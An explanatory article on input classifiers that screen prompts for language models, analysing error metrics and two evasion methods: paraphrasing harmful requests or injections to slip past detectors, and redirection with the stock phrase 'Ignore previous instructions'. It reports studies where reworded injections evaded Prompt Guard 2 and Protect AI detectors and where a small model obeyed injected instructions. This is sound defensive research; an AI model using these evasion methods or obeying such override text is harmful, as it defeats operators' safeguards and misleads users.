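# Paraphrase and "Ignore Previous Instructions" as Attacks on Input Classifiers

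## Input classifiers and how their errors are counted

An input classifier is a program that scores a prompt or document as harmful or harmless before a large language model acts on it. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents place one in front of the model (the protected model), and the system blocks high-scoring inputs or sends them to a slower check. The protected model has usually been trained to refuse bad requests, but companies add a classifier because that training isn't yet robust enough to rely on by itself, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

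Readable text can cause some classifier errors. One way is paraphrase, which rewords a request without changing what it asks for. Suppose a classifier blocks questions about baking bread. Its makers will have trained it on sentences like "How do I bake a loaf of bread?" The question "What does a baker do with flour, water and yeast before the shop opens?" asks for much the same thing but shares hardly any of the wording. A person recognizes this at once, but whether the classifier still blocks the question depends on what it learned in training. Researchers test this by rewording texts and counting how many more attacks get through, or how often the label changes (the label flip rate).

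The other way is redirection, text that instructs a language model to drop its current instructions and follow others. The standard example is "Ignore previous instructions", a phrase in circulation since 2022. The target can be the protected model, or the classifier if it is also a language model that follows instructions. Security researchers call redirection prompt injection when it comes from text that the system should treat as data, and indirect prompt injection when that text is in a document, an email or the output of a tool. A jailbreak is any prompt built to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. It may use paraphrase, redirection, both or neither.

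### What the classifier reads

The smallest unit an input classifier can judge is a single string of text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a free detector, takes up to 512 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so developers have to split longer inputs into segments and scan each one. A classifier given only a single string has no information about who wrote it or what came before it.

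A classifier that reads messages one at a time can be at a serious disadvantage in a conversation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind include test conversations that open with ordinary security questions and turn malicious only over several turns, and such a classifier may find nothing to block in any single message. Many systems therefore give the classifier the conversation and ask it to judge the latest message. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) instructs its classifiers to work this way, and the model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) does the same. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, goes further with an "exchange classifier", which is more than an input classifier because it scores the prompt and then keeps scoring while the protected model writes its answer.

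An AI agent fetches web pages, reads mail and calls other programs, and every result enters the protected model's context alongside the user's own words. These results also need screening, and there are many of them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates detectors on this task, partly with tool outputs in JSON, a data format very unlike chat.

### The kinds of classifier

A keyword filter blocks text that contains listed words or patterns. It is fast, and it is easy to see why it blocked something, but it takes no account of meaning. A filter with "smash" on its list would block "How do I smash a ball in tennis?", which *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) gives as an example of a harmless question containing an alarming word. More elaborate filters add up points. The rule set in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026)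 adds 3.6 points for an attempt to override earlier instructions and 3.1 for text that imitates a system or developer message. It subtracts 1.2 when the prompt seems to be about homework or research and shows none of the more serious signs.

A classifier can also learn the points from labelled examples. In the word-weight model that *PIDS-Bench* (2026) uses as a baseline, "tool" (5.9) and "internal" (5.8) have higher weights than "disregard" (5.2), so an innocent memo about internal tools may be wrongly flagged.

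An encoder classifier is a small language model, such as Prompt Guard 2, that outputs only a label or a score. It turns the string into numbers that represent each word in its context, and a final layer turns those numbers into a score, so in principle it can distinguish "smashed the ball" from "smashed the window". The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters and takes about 92 milliseconds to process a full context window on a data-centre chip; the 22-million-parameter version takes 19. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation, the developer passes in the bare string, with no surrounding prompt. An encoder can't obey an instruction in the text because it can only score the text, but the instruction can still change the score.

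A guard model is a language model, usually a good deal larger, that its makers have fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, started from a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters and a set of about 14,000 labelled prompts and responses. On every run the model receives four things:

- a list of forbidden categories, with descriptions
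- a note on whether to judge the user or the assistant
- the conversation
- the format for the answer

It then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it adds a second line with the categories. An operator can edit the list of categories without retraining the classifier.

Behind the written word there is a number. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write, and Inan and colleagues read the score off the probability of that first word. Padhi and colleagues, at IBM, refine the method. Their model answers Yes or No to the question of whether a message is harmful. They take the 20 most probable first tokens, add up the probabilities of all those that contain "yes" in any spelling or capitalisation, do the same for "no", and compute

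risk = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the two sums are 0.6 and 0.2, the risk is 0.75.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose model prompted, without fine-tuning, to say whether a text is harmful. Kramár and colleagues attached each text to a fixed detection prompt, sent the result to a Gemini model and parsed the reply; eight other prompts brought no significant improvement. One of the judges in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) gets instructions both before and after the user's text. A judge can draw on all of a large model's knowledge, but if it is as capable as the protected model, checking every interaction could double the cost. Like a guard model, it reads the suspect text in the same prompt as its own instructions, so redirection may work on it.

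A probe doesn't read text at all. It is a small classifier that runs on the protected model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token at each layer. The model computes them anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. In the simplest version, the linear probe, training finds one weight for each number in the list, and the score is an average over the tokens:

score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

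Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations for the n tokens and w is the list of weights. Some researchers use a single position instead. For example, *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses the last token of the user's message.

The averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 99% of attacks that placed one harmful sentence in a huge prompt full of computer code, because a single sentence barely changes the mean. A probe that scores every ten-token window and keeps the highest result missed 3%.

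Operators can also chain classifiers into a cascade. Kramár and colleagues used their probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide.

### Harmful content and misplaced instructions

Developers use input classifiers to detect two different things. One is harmful content, which is text that requests or contains something the operator doesn't want the model to deal with. The other is misplaced instructions, which are instructions to the model that appear where they have no authority over it.

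A text can be harmful or misplaced without being both. Padhi and colleagues class "How can I figure out the pin code to a phone?" as harmful, but it is a plain question that doesn't override any instructions. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the predecessor of Prompt Guard 2, comes with an example of the reverse, a casual aside asking the model to recommend one product over all others. No content moderator would object to that sentence, but on a web page that a shopping assistant is reading, it hijacks the assistant's answer. The tennis question is neither harmful nor misplaced, while a web page that orders the assistant to drop its rules and insult the reader is both.

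According to Meta, Prompt Guard 2 labels a prompt by whether it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, "regardless of whether the prompt is potentially harmful". So if it lets through a harmful request that has been politely reworded and contains no override, it has worked as Meta intended. The security company Protect AI has an even narrower detector. *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* limits it to prompt injections in English and excludes jailbreaks. Llama Guard looks for harmful content instead, in six categories such as violence and criminal planning. Granite Guardian and Qwen3Guard cover both harmful content and jailbreaking, which they treat as a separate label that applies only to inputs. Fomin puts harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections and attempts to extract hidden system information into one "malicious" class. Comparing these products' catch rates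 means very little without checking what each is supposed to catch.

Neither target has a clear boundary. For harmful content, the Qwen team added a third label, "controversial", for cases where sensible policies differ. An operator can count those cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On a public test set called Aegis, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. (F1 is a score out of 100 that drops when a classifier misses attacks or raises false alarms.) Since the model is the same, the people who labelled the two sets probably drew the line between safe and unsafe differently.

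Whether an instruction is an injection depends on where it appears. "Summarise this in three bullet points" is normal from a user but odd in the middle of an invoice, and a classifier that gets only the string can't distinguish the two cases. The first Prompt Guard had a separate label for injections, but Meta dropped it from the second version because the objective had proved too broad to be useful. Harmless documents, especially technical manuals, also contain many commands. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a full set of defences interfered with 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, and most of the affected texts contained instruction-like language.

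### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

Most classifiers give each input a score and block it if the score is at or above a chosen threshold. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of attacks that the classifier passes. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Papers often give the catch rate (also called recall), which is one minus the miss rate. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

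A score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean even odds, so it is not necessarily the right threshold. The small open detector *prompt guard oss small* uses a threshold of about 0.207, which kept false alarms within 1% on its developers' validation data, though they warn that the rate may not hold on other data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) criticizes the wider practice of treating scores as confidence. A detector can give a real attack a score close to zero, which is worse than a borderline miss because the application then trusts the text more.

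The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms for everyday prompts, 5 on missed attacks, and 2 on false alarms for harmless questions about cybersecurity. False alarms on everyday prompts get ten times the weight of missed attacks because nearly all users are ordinary users. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's production traffic, whereas the earlier generation had refused 0.38%.

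A false-alarm rate also means little without a description of the harmless inputs used to measure it. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of everyday coding prompts and 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions. The data used to set the threshold matters too. *Passing the Test You Trained On* reports catch rates at 1% false alarms, with the threshold chosen on the same harmless texts used in the evaluation. It notes that this makes the detectors look better, since a real deployment has to choose the threshold in advance.

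To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. AUC is the chance that a random attack scores above a random harmless input, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

A classifier can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a low false-alarm rate. On Meta's private English test set, the first Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 and the second has 0.998, but with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the first caught 21.2% of attacks and the second catches 97.5%. AUC averages the share of attacks caught over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1%, where most operators want to be, has only a hundredth of the weight. A classifier could catch nothing in that range and everything above it, and still have an AUC of 0.99. Akinrele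 and Gowda found a milder case with a word-weight model, which reached an AUC of 0.92 on a set of injections mixed with harmless lookalikes but caught 23% of the attacks at 1% false alarms.

### Why accuracy misleads when attacks are rare

Accuracy is the share of all inputs that a classifier labels correctly. It is close to useless in deployment because nearly all traffic is harmless.

Suppose 100,000 prompts arrive and 100 of them are attacks. The classifier has a false-alarm rate of 1%, so it blocks 999 of the 99,900 harmless prompts. It catches 90 of the attacks at first, but only 30 after the attackers reword their prompts.

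| | Attacks caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 0 | 0 | 99.90% | no alarms |
| Original wording | 90 | 999 | 98.99% | 8.3% |
| Reworded attacks | 30 | 999 | 98.93% | 2.9% |

Using no classifier gives the highest accuracy in the table. Rewording raises the miss rate from 10% to 70% but changes accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

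The last column is precision. If b is the share of attacks in the traffic (the base rate), c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = b×c / (b×c + (1 − b)×f)

With b at one in a thousand, false alarms far outnumber correct detections. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same numbers to defences against deception and then varies them. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises precision from 8.3% to 47.4%, and having ten times as many attacks raises it to 47.6%. AUC doesn't change with the base rate, so it doesn't reveal the low precision that results when attacks are rare. *PromptShield* (2025) cites the base-rate problem as its reason for choosing a threshold by the false-alarm rate instead of treating the two errors as equally important.

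Measured detectors behave as the formula predicts. For one encoder, *PIDS-Bench* reports a precision of 0.893 when one in ten inputs is an injection, 0.431 when one in a hundred is, and 0.070 when one in a thousand is. The encoder's catch rate is about 75 times its false-alarm rate in all three cases. That ratio is well above the 9 benign inputs per injection in the first case but far below the 999 in the last, where most alarms are therefore false.

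Test sets tend to hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. Fomin's collection of 18 datasets is 47% malicious. Protect AI reports 95.25% accuracy on 20,000 prompts from datasets outside the training data, with a precision of 91.59% and a catch rate of 99.74%. Those three numbers imply that about half of the prompts were injections and that the detector flagged roughly 9% of the harmless ones. In the traffic of the worked example, it would catch practically every attack but raise some 9,300 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms would be correct. That share would be higher if real traffic is easier than the harmless half of the test set, which it may well be, but one cannot tell from the reported accuracy.

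Rewording is also hard for the operator to notice. In the worked example, the classifier raises 1,089 alarms before the attackers change their wording and 1,029 afterwards, a drop of less than 6% that looks like normal daily variation. The 60 extra attacks that get through don't appear in the alarm log, so the operator would need to test the classifier on a known number of attacks to find them.

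## Paraphrase: the same request in other words

Linguists don't agree on what a paraphrase is. *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) lists definitions that require the same meaning, others that require roughly the same meaning, and others that require only that the sentences appear in similar contexts. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy explain that definitions vary so widely because linguists accept approximate equivalence, where a logician would require strict equivalence, and it is hard to say how approximate it may be. To work around this, they list 25 operations that produce "quasi-paraphrases".

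Defining paraphrase by use is more practical for judging a classifier. A rewording is a paraphrase if it asks for the same thing and the answer would serve the same end. Words, syntax, tone and framing can all change. "How do I bake a loaf of bread?" can become an order ("Give me a bread recipe"), a formal enquiry, or a request for a scene in which a baker explains her morning's work to an apprentice. All of these are paraphrases as long as the reply would teach someone to bake bread. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) also gives a case where a question and a directive work as paraphrases in conversation. Misspellings and ciphers fall outside this definition because they disguise the words without changing the phrasing.

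An injection may have no answer to compare, so a paraphrase of it must keep the action the same. For example, two versions of an instruction to recommend a certain kettle are paraphrases if a shopping assistant that obeyed either one would recommend that kettle.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for ordinary questions. Two wordings are equivalent if they ask the same thing, make the same assumptions and have the same answer, so that a person could use either one in the same context. "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?" clearly meet this definition, but other pairs are harder to judge.

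### Four hard cases

The euphemism "Where can I powder my nose?" shares only the word "where" with "Where's the toilet?", but "second door on the left" answers both. It is a paraphrase, at least in a restaurant, but in a theatre dressing room the speaker may want a mirror and some powder. Many idioms have one reading that matches a plain sentence and another that is unrelated to it, and you can't tell from the string alone which one the speaker means.

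*A more general question.* Someone who wants to know how long a rye loaf needs in the oven might ask "How do people bake rye bread?" The reply will probably include the baking time. Medical search has a concept for this, called entailment. In *A question-entailment approach to question answering*, question A entails question B if every answer to B is a complete or partial answer to A. For example, a long message from a 75-year-old with ringing in the ears entails "What is the latest research on Tinnitus?" Entailment can hold in only one direction, which is enough for an attacker, who loses nothing if the reply also covers other things. But the general question may also be innocent, and the classifier's makers may want it to pass. In that case, it would be wrong to count it as a missed attack.

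A user can split one request into two messages. For example, "Which flour should I use for ciabatta, and how long should the dough rest?" can be sent as one question about flour and another about resting time. Answering either message gives only part of the original answer, so neither is a paraphrase of the request, but the two together are. A classifier that judges one message at a time may therefore label both correctly and still let the whole request through.

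Some rewordings are so mild that they no longer contain the original request. "Isn't it lovely how baking bread makes a kitchen smell?" is about bread, but a chatbot will respond by talking about the smell, not by giving a recipe. Likewise, "Plenty of people are fond of this kettle" doesn't tell a shopping assistant to do anything. A classifier is right to pass these sentences. Such rewordings are easy to produce by accident, because softening a request tends to lower its score. Anyone who searches for low-scoring rewordings will therefore tend to find ones that no longer contain the request.

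### How researchers check equivalence

The oldest way to check a paraphrase is to ask people, but their answers depend heavily on what they are asked. Several early studies asked reviewers whether two texts were similar. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) objects that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, even when those words change the meaning, as in "The cake contains nuts" and "The cake contains no nuts." It recommends asking whether the change preserves the meaning.

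Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, did this for four automated attacks that swap words for supposed synonyms until a text classifier changes its label. Reviewers saw the two fragments one above the other with the changed word highlighted, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the meaning had survived. In the best of the four attacks, only 24% of the swaps had an average rating above 5, which stands for "somewhat agree". An attack usually makes several swaps and one bad swap spoils it, so the researchers estimated the share of valid attacks as

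P(valid) = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words and q is the share of swaps that reviewers accept. With q at 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, and an attack that changes three has a 1.4% chance. By this estimate, between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning.

The same paper shows how much of the reported success came from bad synonyms. When the researchers required each substitute to be at least moderately similar to the original word, one attack's success rate on a news classifier fell from 65% to 16%, and another's fell from 79% to 21%. These attacks are primitive compared with a modern language model, which rewrites whole sentences and rarely produces nonsense, so the 96% figure shouldn't be applied to current studies. Rewrites that change the meaning can still inflate success rates, however,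 so *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives two rates for each attack, the usual one and a "real" one that depends on human judgments of whether the meaning was preserved.

Human review is slow, and people disagree with each other. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators judged 150 examples, and their agreement on equivalence had a Cohen's kappa of 0.63 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Their agreement with an LLM judge was similar, at 0.68 and 0.64. The judge was therefore roughly as good as a second person, though the annotators' limited agreement with each other makes that a fairly weak standard.

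Most recent studies use an LLM judge, often with a second automatic test called two-way entailment, in which a small model estimates whether each text implies the other. A pair passes only if the implication holds in both directions. This catches rewordings that drop or add a condition, and it rejects the more general question about rye bread. Faghih and colleagues combine these checks. One model writes the rewordings, a filter removes any that share more than 80% of their words with the original, two other models judge equivalence, and an entailment model makes the final decision. Human annotators agreed with the outcome for 96.9% to 98.0% of 1,072 pairs, depending on the dataset.

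Raw agreement can overstate how well an LLM judge detects changes in meaning. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports 94% raw agreement between people and an LLM judge on whether altered benchmark questions keep their meaning, but the judge rejected only five of 2,400 questions. If it was just as lenient on the questions that people also checked, then people rejected about 6% of those, the judge accepted nearly all of that 6%, and always answering "yes" would have given about the same agreement.

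### The label flip rate

Once researchers have a set of paraphrases for each text, they can count how many texts get inconsistent labels. The label flip rate is

LFR = (texts for which at least one paraphrase gets a different label) / (all texts tested)

A text with twenty paraphrases counts as one flip whether one paraphrase changes the classifier's label or all twenty do. The flip rate therefore depends on how many paraphrases each text has, and studies that use different numbers of paraphrases aren't directly comparable. The calculation also doesn't use the correct labels, so a classifier that labels everything safe has a flip rate of zero, and a rewording that corrects a false alarm counts as a flip.

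Because the label flip rate counts a text if at least one of its paraphrases changes the label, it is also very sensitive to a bad equivalence check. Suppose a classifier is perfect, each text has ten paraphrases, and 2.5% of the paraphrases have changed the meaning enough to deserve the other label, which is about the error rate that human annotators found in the careful procedure above. The chance that a text has at least one such paraphrase is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, so the perfect classifier would have a label flip rate of 22%. If 10% of the paraphrases were faulty, the rate would be 65%. An ordinary miss rate, with one rewording per text, would rise by only 2.5 or 10 percentage points.

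Faghih, Cheng and colleagues' *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) criticizes earlier work on paraphrase for lacking validation, which leaves it unclear whether an inconsistent answer is the model's fault or comes from "meaning drift" in the paraphrase. When the researchers repeated their analysis with stricter judges, their conclusions did not change. Strict checks probably also remove some bold but legitimate rewordings, so the paper treats its paraphrases as a lower bound on the variety of real questions.

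A language model can answer the same question differently on two runs, so not all inconsistency comes from wording. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Qwen-3 8B gave different answers about 6.6% of the time when it was asked an identical question twice, and 17.2% of the time when the second question was a paraphrase. Wording had an effect, but a comparison without the repeated runs would have overstated it. The paper also reports a measure similar to the label flip rate, the share of questions that a model gets right in some wordings and wrong in others. For the median model, this share was between 20% and 55% on five of six benchmarks. Sensitivity to wording is a general property of language models, so models that label text for safety very likely have it too.

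### Guard models on reworded responses

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured label flips in six open guard models: a larger and a smaller version each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They started with texts from ToxiGen, a hate speech detection dataset, and had a small language model reword each one and then judge whether the meaning had stayed the same.

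The texts were chatbot responses, not user prompts, so the results don't directly show how input classifiers behave. The same guard models can also label prompts and are likely to have a similar weakness there, but Pinneri and Louizos didn't measure it.

In Pinneri and Louizos's study, each guard model scores a response from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and the label changes at 0.5. The researchers sorted the original responses into three bands by score and calculated a flip rate for each band.

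| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

High rates in the middle band are expected, because a small change can move a score near 0.5 across the threshold. In the outer bands, half of the responses that Llama Guard 3 8B had confidently labeled unsafe had at least one rewording that it labeled safe. Only one in 400 of the responses it had confidently labeled safe had at least one rewording that it labeled unsafe. All six models have this asymmetry, which favors attackers.

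The left-hand column is probably based on few responses. The paper doesn't give the number in each band, but its appendix lists flip rates for everything below 0.5. The rate for Llama Guard 3 8B is 59.09%, which is 13 out of 22. The other five also match fractions with a denominator under 60, such as 31 out of 39 and 19 out of 32. Only about one in ten two-decimal percentages would match such a fraction by chance, so the models probably called only a few dozen responses unsafe. If the count was 13 out of 22, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 77%. The safe bands must be much larger, because a flip rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 responses.

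The asymmetry is far too large to be an accident of sampling, but the small numbers make the ranking of the models unreliable. With numbers this small, part of the asymmetry may also have a more ordinary explanation. If a guard model calls nearly everything in a dataset safe, some of its few "unsafe" scores will be flukes of wording, and a new wording will tend to bring those scores back towards the rest. Some of the flips would then be corrected false alarms.

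The paper also reports an "average" flip rate of 44.53% for Llama Guard 3 8B. This is the plain mean of the three bands, (50.00 + 83.33 + 0.25) / 3, which gives the same weight to a few dozen responses as to all the others. The share of all responses that flipped must be far lower than 44.53%, probably a few percent at most.

Pinneri and Louizos tested their equivalence judge, Qwen 1.5 4B, on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. The main text gives its precision as over 90%, but the appendix shows that it reached this level only at a very strict confidence setting, where it recognized 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. At the ordinary setting, 64% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. That figure is low partly because only about a quarter of the pairs in the test were equivalent. The share should be much higher among rewordings that a model was asked to write.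 If it were 90%, a judge with the same error rates would be right about 98% of the time when it accepted a pair. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because almost all of the pairs the judge wrongly accepted were close in meaning but not equivalent, which is the kind of mistake a rewriting model makes.

Some of the paper's own examples are not exact paraphrases. One pair is "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" (0.98) and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" (0.41). Only the second implies that the user asked for something unsafe. Another pair is "Don't let anyone in" (0.21) and "Prevent any unauthorized access" (0.90), but the second would allow entry to anyone with a key card. A guard model might be right to score the sentences in each pair differently.

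A smaller experiment avoids the problem. Pinneri and Louizos also used two sets of paraphrases that people had written and checked, one of polite refusals and one of expressions of agreement, and attached them to many different prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every refusal an average safety score of at least 0.95, but the score could drop sharply for particular prompts. "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" averaged 0.976, but in the worst case it scored 0.99 below the standard refusal, nearly the full range of the scale. For a more conventional apology, the largest gap was 0.28. It's hard to see how changing the subject could be unsafe, so I find this better evidence of a real fault than the flip rates in the table.

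Unusual styles flipped more labels than plain rewording did. Paraphrasing in the style of Shakespeare, a legal document, a melodrama or a pirate raised the flip rate for confidently safe responses from under 1% to between 6% and 49%, depending on the model. These flips are false alarms if the original label was right. So a guard model's sensitivity to wording can hurt harmless users who phrase things oddly, as well as help attackers.

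### Injections reworded to evade

Pinneri and Louizos studied natural variation and did not try to fool the models, which they later trained to score paraphrases alike. *Confidently Wrong*, by Md Anas Biswas of the University of Portsmouth, includes a test designed to fool the detector.

The study covers three released detectors, all encoder classifiers: Protect AI's v2 model and the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2. Biswas ran each on 399 harmless prompts from a public dataset and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. Biswas kept these thresholds for every other test, as a company might if it tuned a detector once and then deployed it. The thresholds are very low, between 0.004 and 0.028.

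For indirect injection, Biswas took emails and tables from a benchmark called BIPIA and added one instruction to the end of each. Some instructions insert harmful content, such as a scam. Others hijack the assistant's output with a harmless demand, such as answering in emoji or in another language. Biswas left out benchmark instructions that ask for something ordinary, such as a book recommendation, because a detector is arguably right to let those pass. Including them would have inflated the miss rate, much as a bad paraphrase does.

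The rewording test used 91 of these injections, 13 from each of seven categories, and two of the detectors. A language model was told to reword each injection as ordinary document prose while preserving the instruction. For each detector, Biswas kept the lowest-scoring version, including the original among the candidates. The score could therefore only fall or stay the same, so any rise in the miss rate comes from attacks that the detector had caught in their original wording.

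| | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Protect AI v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, original wording | 0.593 | 0.648 |
| Miss rate, reworded | 0.989 | 0.868 |
| Injections caught, original wording | 37 of 91 | 32 of 91 |
| Injections caught, reworded | 1 of 91 | 12 of 91 |
| Success against the target model, original wording | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| Success against the target model, reworded | 0.154 | 0.198 |

The first row matters as much as the 99% miss rate, because it shows that both detectors missed about six in ten injections before anyone had reworded them. An operator who uses one of these detectors to protect an email assistant has a serious problem even without paraphrase. These miss rates also came with false alarm rates far above 1%, because the threshold didn't carry over to the new material. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14.5% of the harmless emails and tables, and Protect AI's model flagged 39.7%.

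Rewording removed most of the remaining protection. Prompt Guard 2 missed 36 of the 37 injections it had caught before rewording, and Protect AI's model missed 20 of 32. Their miss rates rose by 0.396 (95% confidence interval 0.297 to 0.495) and 0.220 (0.143 to 0.308), so chance is not a plausible explanation. Biswas attributes the result to the detectors' sensitivity to harmful-sounding content, which other experiments in the study examine directly.

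The last two rows of the table show how often a model followed the injected instructions. Biswas gave the documents to a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and asked it for a summary. It followed 38.5% of the original instructions, 15.4% of the reworded versions chosen against Prompt Guard 2, and 19.8% of those chosen against Protect AI's model. Rewording that made an instruction look like ordinary prose to the detector also made it look more like ordinary prose to the model.

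Biswas did not separately check whether the meaning was preserved, so the test against the target model is the only evidence of whether the rewordings still worked as instructions. Many apparently didn't, or worked only weakly. A failure doesn't prove that the meaning changed, since most of the originals failed too. But some of the "misses" in the 99% are probably texts that were barely injections anymore.

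An attacker needs a text that gets past the detector and also works. After rewording, 15.4% of the injections did both against Prompt Guard 2 and 16.5% did against Protect AI's model. Biswas describes this as roughly one injection in six that an automatic rewriter can turn into a working attack. However, in the study's larger set of 210 injections, with the same seven categories in equal proportions and the same target model, 23% and 29% did both in their original wording. So an attacker who reworded everything may well have got fewer working attacks through. The samples differ and the intervals are wide, so the decrease is uncertain, but I see no sign of an increase in the data.

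This doesn't make paraphrase harmless. Biswas chose the rewordings by detector score alone. A real attacker would also check that a rewording still worked, and wouldn't reword an injection that already did. Biswas also points out that the rewriter was weak and that a stronger one should do better. The effect of rewording also varied with the kind of instruction. Demands for emoji always worked in their original form, and 9 of the 13 reworded versions both passed Protect AI's detector and worked. No reworded version did both for ciphers, reversed text or misinformation, which had seldom worked in their original form. These figures are rough, since each category had only 13 injections.

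Jailbreak prompts show a similar trade-off. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that first compares a prompt with a store of known jailbreaks, then has a language model inspect it. To test it, the researchers replaced words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms so that they no longer resembled the stored ones. Only 1.4% of the reworded prompts ended in a successful jailbreak, against 4.9% of the originals, partly because the second check caught most of what got past the first. But the reworded prompts that passed both checks also worked less often, with 20 of 48 (42%) succeeding, compared with about 71% for the originals. The paper suggests that the changes weakened the features that made the prompts effective.

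### Ordinary variation and chosen rewording

The two studies differ in what they reworded (responses in one, injections in the other), the threshold they used (0.5 or near zero), and the kind of classifier they tested, so they should not be treated as a mild and a harsh version of the same test.

They do measure different risks. Pinneri and Louizos estimate how stable a label is when people happen to phrase things differently, which matters to every user, while Biswas estimates what happens when someone writes with the detector in mind and keeps the version that suits them best. The same selection is possible with an LLM judge. *D-Judge* (2026), a defence against multi-turn jailbreaks, used a language model to rewrite moderately harmful responses so that they would seem more or less harmful to a judge, and kept only rewrites that passed two-way entailment. This produced a dataset of pairs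 with the same meaning but different scores. Because the pairs were selected for that difference, the dataset can't show how often an ordinary rewording would shift a score.

The label flip rate counts a text if at least one of its paraphrases changes the label, so it measures the risk from an attacker who can try every paraphrase and needs only one success. A user who phrases a request once is much less likely to see the label change. If a text has ten paraphrases and each has an independent 6.7% chance of changing the label, the label flip rate is 50%, but a single rewording changes the label only one time in fifteen.

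Faghih and colleagues work out the general relationship for questions and answers, and the arithmetic carries over to classifiers. Let a be the share of wordings of a given request that the classifier catches. Someone who tries k different wordings gets at least one of them through with probability

1 − aᵏ

Suppose two classifiers each catch 90% of attacks on average. The first catches nine requests out of ten in every wording and never catches the tenth. The second catches every request in 90% of its wordings. In a test with one wording per request, both miss 10%. If an attacker tries five wordings of each request, at least one wording gets through for 10% of requests with the first classifier and 41% with the second.

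## Redirection: instructions aimed at the model and at the classifier

Unlike rewording, which removes telltale words from a text, redirection adds an instruction that may itself reveal the attack. Whether it helps an attacker get past a classifier depends on the kind of classifier and on whether the instruction is aimed at the classifier or the model.

### The phrase since 2022

Some of the earliest known attacks of this kind targeted classification. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) reports that the company wrote to OpenAI on May 3, 2022, after finding that injected text could subvert classification tasks on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. Preamble published the disclosure on September 22.

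Its researchers had already described the flaw in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues), published on September 5, 2022. They asked GPT-3 and several smaller models to classify an item, then added a sentence telling the model to ignore previous instructions and give the item a different label. Classification quality fell significantly. None of the models was fine-tuned, so they differed from the safety classifiers that companies deploy. But the paper showed that a language model asked to label a text may take the label from the text itself.

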